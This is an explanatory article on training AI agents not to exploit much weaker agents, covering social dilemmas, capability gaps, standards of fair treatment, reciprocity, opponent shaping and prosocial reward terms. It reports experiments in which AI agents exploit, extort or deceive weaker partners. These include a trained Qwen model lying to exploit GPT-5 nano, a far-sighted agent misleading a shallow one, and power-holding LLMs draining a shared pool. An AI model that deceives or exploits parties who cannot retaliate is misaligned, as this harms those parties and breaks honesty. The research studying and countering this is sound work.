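# Training AI agents to treat much weaker agents well

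## What it means for a strong agent to treat a weak one well

An AI agent will often be more capable than some of the agents or people it acts among. It may plan further ahead, know more, or control more of what they all depend on. Developers commonly train such agents to maximise reward, and if the reward covers only the agent's own success, training gives it no reason to spare anyone who cannot retaliate. Researchers have tried to change this in several ways. Some reward the agent for how others fare, some have it serve a person whose goals it must work out, and some rely on the weaker side's ability to return help or harm. Each approach assumes some idea of good treatment, and there is more than one such idea to choose from.

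### Agents, rewards and dilemmas

An agent is a program or person that observes an environment and acts in it to achieve a goal. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Reinforcement learning (RL) shapes the policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The algorithm normally maximises the return, a sum of rewards over time in which later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

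Multi-agent RL puts several agents into one environment. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes how they interact. At each step, the environment is in some state s. Each agent i gets its own observation, which may show only part of the state, and picks an action aᵢ. The next state depends on s and on the joint action a, which combines all the agents' actions. Each agent then receives its own reward, rᵢ(s, a). Agent 1's reward therefore depends on what every agent does, but ordinary training adjusts agent 1's policy only to increase r₁. If agent 2 loses everything, that affects agent 1's training only as far as it changes r₁.

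In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or heads-up poker, one side's gain is the other's equal loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts these with general-sum games, where the total can grow or shrink and one agent may gain without the other losing. The best-studied general-sum games are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. Four payoffs describe the two-player case:

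- R (reward) goes to each player if both cooperate.
- P (punishment) goes to each if both defect.
- T (temptation) goes to a player who defects against a cooperator.
- S (the "sucker's payoff") goes to that cooperator.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, list the conditions for a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Players must also have a motive to defect, either greed, because exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with them (T > R), or fear, because mutual defection is better than being exploited (P > S). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both motives are present and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each.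 Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, note that agents that each learn to maximise their own reward frequently end up at mutual defection.

These conditions assume that each side can hurt the other. Suppose one player becomes so strong that it gets about 5 by defecting and about 3 by cooperating, whatever the weak player does. Its P has then risen to about the level of its T. The first condition fails because P is now larger than R, meaning the strong player does better under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. Little has changed for the weak player, but the strong one no longer faces a dilemma and simply chooses whether to take from the weak one. Methods that work by showing an agent that cooperation serves its own long-term interest can't help here, because the strong player has no such interest.

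### Kinds of capability gap

A capability gap is a difference between two agents in power to act, foresight, information or speed of learning. The weaker party is the one that is less capable and has little ability to retaliate or notice harm. These advantages often occur together, but they work differently.

Power and information are the easiest to vary by experiment. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of the same language model draw money from a shared pool of $120. Whatever they left doubled each round, up to the original $120, and the pool collapsed if they left too little. In the symmetric game, all four chose at once, with a limit of $30 each. A "boss" had the same limit but moved last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also moved last and could take everything left. In the final version, the king also told the others how large the pool was,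 and could lie. Six models from 2024 and 2025 were tested, with five runs per model in each condition. The pool lasted all twelve rounds in 27 of 30 symmetric runs, 14 with a boss, 7 with a king and 4 with a king who could lie. Because the players in each run were copies of one model, they differed only in position. Thirty runs per condition is not many, but the biggest drop came with the boss, whose only advantage was moving last and seeing what the others took.

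Private information has a similar effect in bargaining. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) pairs a supplier with a purchaser and varies what the supplier knows, from a vague hint that the purchaser is in a hurry to the purchaser's actual budget limit. The supplier exploited the purchaser when it knew a great deal. When the information asymmetry was moderate, market failure was more likely than exploitation.

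A gap in foresight is harder for the weaker agent to see. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that model one another to different depths. A shallow agent may assume its partner has fixed habits, while a deeper one models the shallow agent's beliefs about it. The shallow agent cannot in general infer the deeper one's intentions, because it does not consider that anyone could be that sophisticated. In the paper's simulation, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money in each of twelve rounds, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The deeper sender opens with a generous offer. A simple self-interested sender would hardly ever do that, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random, in which case refusing them would achieve nothing. The sender then cuts its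 offers sharply, and the receiver goes on accepting them. By the end, the sender keeps 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected it to.

The receiver could have retaliated in each of those rounds. The ability to retaliate should therefore count as a separate gap between strong and weak agents. An agent may lack it because none of its moves would hurt the other side, or because it has such a move but never sees a reason to make it. Alon and colleagues propose a defence based on this. Their weaker agent checks whether its partner's behaviour fits any type it knows, and if none fits, it becomes uncooperative without understanding what is going on.

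Speed of learning can create a gap even between agents of similar design. Weis and colleagues trained an agent to work out its partner's strategy and adapt to it within a single game of 100 rounds, then froze it and trained a newcomer against it. The newcomer learned to extort the first agent by exploiting its readiness to adapt, which is normally a strength. It pushed the first agent into cooperating on unfair terms and collected the larger share of the reward.

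Most laboratory work does not study these gaps. According to Hu and colleagues, most multi-agent RL studies assume that the agents are alike. Their classification covers five kinds of difference: what agents observe, how the environment acts on them, how they act on it, what reward they get and what policy they follow. It identifies differences between agents but does not rank them by strength. Studies of unequal social dilemmas usually vary the payoffs or the effects of actions. For example, an apple may be worth more to one agent, or its weapon may have a wider reach. Demir and colleagues vary both and leave differences in learning ability to future work.

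For people facing advanced AI, foresight, information and speed of learning probably matter more than payoffs do. Someone who gets a bad price can often see that it is bad and complain or go elsewhere, but someone in the position of Alon's receiver sees nothing to complain about. The number of agents matters too. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether people have AI agents acting for them at all, how good those agents are, and how many they can deploy. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports some early evidence of predictable losses for the less well-equipped side when AI agents negotiate, but adds that such agents could also reduce the power that online platforms now have over their users.

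### Four standards of good treatment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, and notes that nobody blames a chess player for using a weakness in the opponent's defence. "Unfair" is hard to define, so a more mechanical definition is useful for training. Under this definition, a strong agent exploits a weaker one when it uses the capability gap to gain by leaving the weaker one worse off than under a stated baseline. The baseline might be what the weaker agent gets when the strong agent is absent or follows some reference policy.

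A strong agent can treat a weaker party well in at least four senses: it can leave the weaker party no worse off than the baseline, share the gains from their dealings fairly, preserve the weaker party's ability to act for itself, or actively help it. Even in a very small example, the same action can be good treatment in one sense but not in another.

A weak agent alone in an orchard gets 4 apples. A strong agent arrives and can bring about any one of four splits.

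| Split | Strong agent | Weak agent | Total | Weak agent, compared with being alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | −3 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | +1 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 9 | +2 |

An agent trained on its own reward picks A. An agent trained on the total rejects D, the weak agent's best outcome, but has no preference among A, B and C, which all come to 10 apples, so it has no reason to leave the weak agent 5 apples rather than 1. The no-worse-off standard, with 4 apples as the baseline, rules out only A, so a strong agent that otherwise follows its own reward picks B and keeps everything it adds. An agent trained for equality picks C. An agent trained to actively help picks D, if that means doing the most for the weaker agent, and the total is then one apple lower.

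Sharing gains fairly is different from equalizing totals, because gains depend on what each side would have had without the other. One well-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the outcome with the largest product of the two agents' gains. Suppose apples measure how well off each agent is. Outcome C leaves the strong agent with 5 apples and outcome D leaves it with 3, while the weak agent gains 1 from C and 2 from D. If the strong agent would have 2 apples alone, it gains 3 from C and 1 from D, so the products are 3 and 2 and the rule picks C. If the strong agent would have nothing alone, the products are 5 and 6 and the rule picks D, even though nothing about the weak agent has changed.

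The table leaves out the weak agent's ability to act. Suppose the strong agent achieves C by fencing off the orchard and handing five apples over the fence, and B by leaving alone the trees that the weak agent can reach. C gives the weak agent more apples, but only as long as the strong one keeps handing them over. Someone who cares about preserving options would choose B. One formal measure of the ability to act is empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions determine its future states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between exploitation and oppression, which it describes as depriving someone of freedoms or opportunities they are entitled to. Oppression can be wrong even if the oppressor gains nothing. A strong agent that puts up the fence by accident, or for no benefit, has exploited nobody, so a rule against exploitation alone would not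 cover these cases.

Each standard has a problem, and for the no-worse-off standard it is choosing the baseline. In the encyclopedia's example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is far better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one. Similarly, split B in the orchard is harmless if the baseline is the strong agent's absence, but exploitative if the baseline is an equal split. A strong agent could also manipulate the baseline. If it first stripped the lower branches, so that the weak agent alone would find only one apple, split A would meet the standard. The baseline therefore has to be the situation before the strong agent began to interfere.

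Requiring equal division of gains gives an odd result in the desert case. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, nearly all of the gain from the sale goes to the hiker, so the rule would make the hiker the exploiter. This is one reason few current theories of exploitation rest on equality. Some defenders of the duty to help tie it to basic needs. They argue that anyone who deals with people whose needs are unmet should see to those needs rather than treat them as an opening for profit. The usual objection is moral hazard, since a party that can count on rescue may take risks it would otherwise avoid. This objection is stronger between two traders than between a person and a vastly more capable system, which would lose little by helping, but it still applies in the second case.

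The claim that an agent does not exploit weaker parties is therefore incomplete until someone names the baseline, though none of this shows that any one standard is correct.

### Non-exploitation is not non-exploitability

Game-playing research has a precise notion with a confusingly similar name, exploitability. In *FightLadder*, a set of fighting games for testing competitive RL, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) define a policy's exploitability as what the best possible opponent earns against it, minus what that opponent would earn at a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, while picking each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

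Non-exploitability in this sense protects the agent that has it, whereas non-exploitation protects the other agents. For example, an agent that cooperates unconditionally in the prisoner's dilemma exploits no one but is completely exploitable.

Poker research shows the opposite combination, agents that are hard to exploit and good at exploiting others. Equilibrium play is safe but wins less than it could against weak opponents, and several recent systems try to win more. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains a poker agent to stay close to equilibrium against sound players and to move towards the most profitable response the worse its opponent plays. In a small version of the game, against twelve flawed opponents, it won on average 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did (a big blind is the standard unit of betting). Against the most reckless of the twelve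 it won 0.821 more, and against an equilibrium opponent it gave up only about 0.05. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) reports an agent that earns about twice as much from weak players as a comparable system without memory of earlier hands, with no loss against equilibrium play. Poker players have all agreed to this kind of contest, but the same skill at finding and using a partner's weaknesses would be much harder to justify in a negotiation over someone's rent.

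An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy may seem gentler than one built to exploit weak opponents, but any restraint it shows is a side effect of ignoring who the opponent is. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents a superhuman agent for a form of chess with hidden pieces. Because this agent does not model its opponent, it may do less well against weak players than an exploiter would, but it will still beat nearly all of them.

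The usual test also measures how much other agents can exploit the trained agent, whereas the concern here is how much it exploits them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the practical version, which freezes the trained policy and trains a new agent against it to see how much the new agent can extract. A test for non-exploitation would freeze the strong agent, pair it with weak partners, and compare those partners' results against a baseline.

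Some training objectives do keep the two concerns apart. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) penalises a policy separately for being exploited by adversarial opponents, for colluding with a willing partner, and for causing harm outside the dealings between the two agents, such as depleting a resource. In social dilemmas, the third penalty measures how far total welfare falls below the best achievable. In the orchard example, that shortfall would be zero for A, B and C alike, so the strong agent would receive no such penalty for the split that leaves the weak agent with one apple.

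## Reciprocity, and what happens to it when one side cannot retaliate

Reciprocity means returning help for help and harm for harm. When two agents meet repeatedly, it can give even a purely self-interested agent a reason to behave well, because taking advantage of the other side now brings worse treatment later. This doesn't require changing what the agent wants, but it does require that the other side have some way to make the agent worse off.

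### Why independent learners defect

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation worthwhile, because each player can base its next move on the other's last one. The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Independent RL agents rarely learn such rules. Each one treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Early in training, both act more or less at random, so the partner's next move hardly depends on the agent's last one. Defecting earns more in the current round and doesn't seem to lower later rewards, so training makes it more likely. The partner learns to defect for the same reason, and once both defect, neither gains by cooperating alone. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, ran this experiment 50 times with payoffs of −1 each for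 mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Independent learners ended up averaging −1.98 per round.

### How much a threat has to hurt

Game theorists call the harshest form of reciprocity grim trigger. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Its partner can keep cooperating or defect, and the value of each option depends on the payoffs T, R and P and on γ, the discount factor for later rewards.

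- Cooperating in every round is worth R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).
- Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + γP/(1 − γ).

Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP, and rearranging gives:

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the partner gains 2 by defecting and then loses 2 in every later round, so γ must be at least 0.5. If γ is the chance that another round will follow, the interaction must last at least two rounds on average.

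Now suppose one player is weak, and its defection hurts the strong player less than before. The strong player's P rises, while its T and R stay at 5 and 3.

| Strong player's payoff once the weak one defects (P) | Its loss per round, compared with cooperating | Smallest γ that sustains its cooperation | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 11 |
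| 3 | 0 | none below 1 | – |

In the last row, even a very patient strong agent has no selfish reason to cooperate, unless it also expects to meet someone stronger. The threat of retaliation restrains only the weak player, whose condition for cooperating is still 0.5 because the strong player can cut the weak player's payoff from 3 to 1.

Retaliation also deters less if the weak player is slow to notice harm. Suppose it can cut the strong player's payoff all the way to 1 but takes five rounds to notice. The strong player collects 5 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes γ⁵ ≥ 0.5, so γ has to be at least 0.87. If the weak player never notices, no value of γ is high enough.

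Weak parties can sometimes make up for this by acting together. If ten of them can each lower the strong player's payoff by 0.2, and the losses add up, a joint refusal to cooperate lowers that payoff from 3 to 1 and the threshold returns to 0.5. A strike works in roughly this way when an employer could easily replace any one worker. But the weak parties have to coordinate, and a strong agent might be able to prevent that.

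Even a credible threat of retaliation doesn't settle what counts as fair. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) examines a game in which the two players have different costs and benefits. Suppose that mutual defection gives both nothing and mutual cooperation gives the strong player 6 and the weak one 2. A strategy that is "fair" in the paper's sense keeps payoffs on the line between those two outcomes, so the strong player always gets three times as much. A strategy that enforces equality keeps the two payoffs equal instead. Tit-for-tat enforces equality when the players have the same costs and benefits, but when these differ, fairness in the paper's sense is no longer the same as equality.

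### Looking ahead to the other agent's learning

The condition above says when cooperation can last, not whether learning agents will find it. Opponent shaping is a family of methods for helping them find it. An agent that uses one takes account of how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns. ("Opponent" is the field's usual word and includes partners.)

The first of these methods was LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, by Foerster and colleagues. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected returns, each of which depends on both policies. An ordinary learner changes θ¹ in whatever direction raises V¹, as if θ² were fixed. A LOLA agent goes through three steps:

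1. It predicts its partner's next learning step, on the assumption that the partner is an ordinary learner. That step is Δθ² = η∇₂V², where ∇₂ is the direction in θ² that raises the value fastest and η is the size of the step.
2. It estimates what its own return will be after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²).
3. It changes θ¹ to raise that later return.

LOLA adds one term to the ordinary update, proportional to (∇₂V¹)ᵀ(∇₁∇₂V²). The first factor measures how much the agent's return depends on its partner's policy, and the second measures how a change in the agent's policy would redirect the partner's learning. The extra term reinforces answering cooperation with cooperation, because doing so makes cooperating more profitable for a partner that is still learning. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and played in line with tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for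 independent learners.

A power gap would shrink the first factor. If a strong agent's return does not depend on the weak agent's policy, the factor is zero, so the extra term disappears and LOLA becomes ordinary selfish learning. If the weak agent can make only a small difference, the term is small and the gain from defecting will probably outweigh it. This is an inference from the formula, since the experiments give both players the same payoffs.

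The experiments do cover a gap in foresight. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, compared LOLA with a more far-sighted method, M-FOS. LOLA looks one learning step ahead, whereas M-FOS treats a partner's whole course of learning as one long game. It chooses a policy, lets the partner update, chooses again, and learns by trial and error which sequence of policies brings the most reward over 100 updates. These are the average payoffs per round in their tournament, where mutual cooperation again pays −1 and mutual defection −2:

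| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner and ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The ordinary learner did better with a LOLA agent than with another ordinary learner, although LOLA took the larger share. With M-FOS it scored below −2, which is what each side gets when both defect. M-FOS played something like tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched between plain defection and extortion. An extortion strategy makes cooperating the partner's best response but keeps most of the gains for the extortioner. Extortion alone cannot push a partner below −2, because the partner could always defect. The ordinary learner fell below −2 because, although it could retaliate, its small updates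 never caught up with a policy that kept changing.

LOLA and M-FOS both used foresight to maximise only their own reward. LOLA taught the learner to cooperate, which left it better off than it would have been with a partner like itself. M-FOS, which looked further ahead, exploited the learner by setting it up for a loss, leaving it worse off than it would have been with such a partner.

LOLA agents also behave aggressively in some games. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and lose 100 points each if neither swerves. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA agents drove straight to force the other side to swerve. This worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 points. *COLA* (2022) calls this kind of behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt.

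The shaping agent's goal makes a large difference to how its partner fares. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, paired two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One updated after every 20-round game, and the other, the shaper, updated only after observing five of its partner's updates. Two ordinary learners got 1.00 each from mutual defection. A selfish shaper got 3.96 and left its partner with 0.10. It cooperated enough at first to keep the partner cooperating, then gradually stopped. Partners that were more cooperative at the start got slightly less, 0.01 on average compared with 0.07 for the least cooperative. The researchers then changed the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation earned the highest reward. The same method now led to mutual cooperation in every run, and the partner got 2.86. Other researchers have steered human learners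 for both selfish and fair ends in simple laboratory tasks.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA needs access to its partner's policy, or a good estimate of it, and its calculations become impractical for large models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler rule that does much the same job. It uses the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out for an agent than its average result in that situation. Write A¹ₜ for agent 1's advantage in round t and A²ₜ for agent 2's. Ordinary training makes agent 1's action more likely if A¹ₜ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ₜ with:

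A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …) A²ₜ

The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for agent 1 so far, with recent rounds counting most, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Agent 1 becomes more likely to take actions that are good for agent 2 if things have gone well, and less likely if they have gone badly.

Suppose that β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. If the only earlier round went well for agent 1, with an advantage of 1, then A* = −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.62, and cooperation becomes more likely even though it is worse for agent 1. If that round had an advantage of −1, A* would be −2.62 and cooperation would become much less likely. Over many games, this produces something close to tit-for-tat.

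Duque and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that each agent learns to maximise its own return and that its probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with that action's return. Agent 1 can then influence agent 2 by changing the returns of agent 2's actions. They also prove that LOLA's extra term can take a similar form. In a game about dividing items, their agents cooperated with each other and did not lose out to a player that claimed everything. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards also cooperated with each other, but they lost out to selfish agents.

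The rule also works with more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the general version, which adds one term for each of the other agents.

As with LOLA, the extra term exists because agent 2's behaviour affects agent 1's return. If agent 2's behaviour has no effect on that return, agent 1 gains nothing by influencing it. Duque and colleagues also prove that their term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it will not move agents away from one they have reached, even if the strong agent takes everything there and the weak one can do nothing about it. They did not test such a case.

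### Training language models to reciprocate

Language models do not start from random behaviour. They have learned from human writing and often cooperate at first, so ordinary RL might have affected them differently. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested this with open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models played three games of ten rounds:

- The first was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The moves had the labels A and B, to make the game harder to recognise.
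- In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both can see all the values. Each says how many of each item it wants to keep. If they claim more than there are, they share the items in proportion to their claims.
- Trust-and-Split has the same rule for ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Private rock, paper or scissors hands decide which player is which. The players can send one message each before making their claims.

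Ordinary RL led to greedy play in all three games and all three model families. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models at first scored above the mutual-defection payoff, then drifted down to it. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

Advantage Alignment largely prevented this. Over eight training runs, the models learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and got about 86 percent of the full cooperative payoff in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, six of the eight runs learned to leave the coins to whichever player valued them more. Against greedy partners, these models almost always became greedy too.

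In a single run, the researchers also used ordinary RL to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by lying about which hand beat which. When the researchers trained new agents the same way against six of the Advantage Alignment models, those agents learned to cooperate, because cooperating was the best response to a partner that retaliated.

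Retaliation is unusually easy in this game. In Trust-and-Split, each player averages 50 points per round under full cooperation and 27.5 under mutual greed. A player with the low-value hand can gain 5 points by claiming all the coins and getting half of them, but if both players then stay greedy, it loses 22.5 points in every later round. A discount factor of about 0.18 is therefore enough to sustain cooperation, and the training used 0.96. If one player were strong enough to ignore the other's claims, it would average 55 points by taking all the coins every time, more than the 50 it gets from cooperating, and the weaker player would get nothing. The study has no such player, but by this arithmetic its method would give a strong agent no selfish reason to hold back.

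### Cooperation that grows out of extortion

Weis and colleagues produced cooperation without building any shaping rule into their agents. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves alone what kind of partner they had. In ten training runs, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents whom they were facing, training ended in mutual defection.

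The researchers trace the cooperation to a chain of effects. Playing many different strategies teaches an agent to adapt to its partner within a single game. Adapting makes it open to extortion, which is how the newcomer that trained against a frozen copy could exploit it. One kind of newcomer got about 1.25 per round from its victim, compared with the 1 that mutual cooperation pays in this version of the game. When two extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative. With one of the two learning algorithms, however, some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

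*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found a similar sequence in agents that shape their partners' learning over many games. These agents extorted ordinary learners, and moved from extortion to cooperation only when they played each other.

Both results seem to depend on each side being able to hurt the other. An extortioner comes under pressure to cooperate when its partner can extort it back. Otherwise, the only pressure is to extort. This too is an inference, because neither study makes one player weaker by changing the payoffs, but it fits well with how the frozen agents and ordinary learners were treated.

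### Partners who never retaliate

The trained agents differed in how they treated partners that could retaliate but never did. The Advantage Alignment agents, both the small ones and the language models, kept cooperating with a partner that always cooperated, even though they could have earned more by defecting, at no risk. Weis and colleagues found that their own agents, partway through training, mostly defected once they had identified their partner as playing a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat.

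The difference probably comes from the partners the agents had in training. The Advantage Alignment agents trained mainly against copies of themselves, which learned to punish defection, and met unconditional cooperators only in the tests. Their restraint seems to be a habit from dealing with equals. The agents of Weis and colleagues had played many fixed strategies, including some that hardly punished defection. This variety led them to cooperate with equals, but it also taught them which partners they could safely exploit. If this is right, training an Advantage Alignment agent with partners that never retaliate might weaken its restraint, but neither team tried it.

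In all these games, the two players had equal power. Borah's shared-pool experiments did vary power, and overuse of the pool rose by 304 percent with a boss who moved last and by 533 percent with a king who could also take everything left. Those models had no special training in reciprocity, and a collapsed pool also hurt whoever was in charge. The experiments therefore show how badly models without this training can handle unequal power, but they don't test whether models trained to reciprocate would still do so when power is unequal.

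## Adding concern for others to the reward

Reciprocity protects a weak agent only if that agent can retaliate. Developers can instead add a term to the strong agent's reward that depends on how others fare. Researchers call this prosocial reward shaping. Harming a partner then lowers the strong agent's own reward, even if the partner can't retaliate. How well this protects the partner depends on the term's form and weight.

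### Three formulas in the orchard

The simplest form is a weighted sum. For two agents, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as:

u = r_self + λ r_other

Here u is the reward the agent trains on, and λ is its altruism level. When λ is 0, the agent is selfish. When λ is 1, it values the other agent's reward as much as its own, and when λ is below 0, it gains when the other agent loses.

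Inequity aversion comes from a model of human behaviour that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999:

u = r_self − α max(r_other − r_self, 0) − β max(r_self − r_other, 0)

One penalty, with weight α, lowers the agent's reward when it is behind other agents, and another, with weight β, lowers it when it is ahead. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) likens the first to envy and the second to guilt. With more than two agents, each penalty is an average over the others.

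Social value orientation comes from social psychology, and McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave it to RL agents. It turns the two rewards into an angle and penalises the distance from a target angle, with weight w:

θ = arctan(r_other / r_self)

u = r_self − w |θ_target − θ|

An agent that takes everything is at 0°, and equal rewards are at 45°. The table applies the formulas to the strong agent in the orchard.

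| Split (strong, weak) | Weighted sum | Inequity aversion | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 1) | 9 + λ | 9 − 8β | 6° |
| B (6, 4) | 6 + 4λ | 6 − 2β | 34° |
| C (5, 5) | 5 + 5λ | 5 | 45° |
| D (3, 6) | 3 + 6λ | 3 − 3α | 63° |

With the weighted sum, the strong agent takes A for any λ below 1. Moving from A to B or C means giving up one apple for every apple the weak agent gains, so it does this only if it values the weak agent's apples more than its own. It picks C if λ is between 1 and 2, and D if λ is above 2. Moderate altruism makes no difference here, but it would if each apple the strong agent gave up brought the weak one three, because any λ above a third would then be enough.

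With inequity aversion, the strong agent chooses A until β exceeds 0.5, then switches directly to C. It never chooses D, because the formula doesn't reward an agent for letting the other get ahead. With social value orientation and a target of 45°, the strong agent also chooses C once w exceeds about 0.10 per degree.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) combine altruism with fairness in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. They raise each reward to a power before adding the rewards together, so that a reward counts for more if its recipient has little. In two games about shared resources, their agents collected more in total than inequity-averse agents and divided it more equally.

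In longer games, agents rarely collect rewards at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running sums, in which each new reward counts in full and older ones fade. A reward stays in the sum for some time, so the agent is penalized repeatedly for being ahead. With the settings Demir and colleagues use, the sum keeps 89.1 percent of its value from one step to the next, so a single apple counts about nine times over. This is why the values of β in these experiments are far below the 0.5 in the orchard.

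### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested inequity aversion with groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and they never grow back in a patch that agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent can fire a beam at another agent, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's.

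In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt-like penalty, two of them regularly cleared large amounts of waste and the group's total reward was high. Cleaning was the quickest way for an agent to stop being ahead, since it gave the others more to eat. Envy didn't help, because fining a free-rider doesn't clear any waste.

In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt, which helped only a little. A single envious agent among the five kept the apples growing by fining those who took too much. But the group lost a huge part of its gains to fines.

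The envy penalty relies on the agent that is behind to punish others, so it does not help a weak agent that cannot punish anyone. The guilt penalty can still protect a weak agent because it acts on the agent that is ahead. Hughes and colleagues ran a small test of this with two agents in separate rooms. All the apples were in one room, and the agent there could press a button to send whatever it had not yet eaten to the other. The second agent could do nothing in return, so reciprocity could not have produced any sharing. Selfish agents never pressed the button, while agents with the guilt-like penalty often did, although they could only lose apples by doing so.

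In a similar test, one agent started with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer one could press a button that destroyed the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples.

### Giving without being exploited

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit. In Cleanup, guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because otherwise the selfish agents could leave the cleaning to the guilty ones.

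A method called LASE tries to avoid this. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, have each agent give away part of its reward, and the size of the gift depends on how friendly the recipient has been. In a group of N agents, the share that goes to a given partner is:

share = (Q_actual − Q_expected) / ((N − 1)(Q_best − Q_worst))

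Each Q is the giver's estimate of its own future reward. Q_actual is the estimate given what the partner did, and Q_expected is the estimate given what the giver thought the partner would do. Q_best and Q_worst are the estimates for the most and least helpful things the partner could have done. If the result is negative, the giver keeps everything. Suppose there are two agents, and the partner's possible moves would leave the giver with either 10 or 2. If the giver thought both moves were equally likely, it expected 6. When the partner makes the helpful move, the share is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or half.

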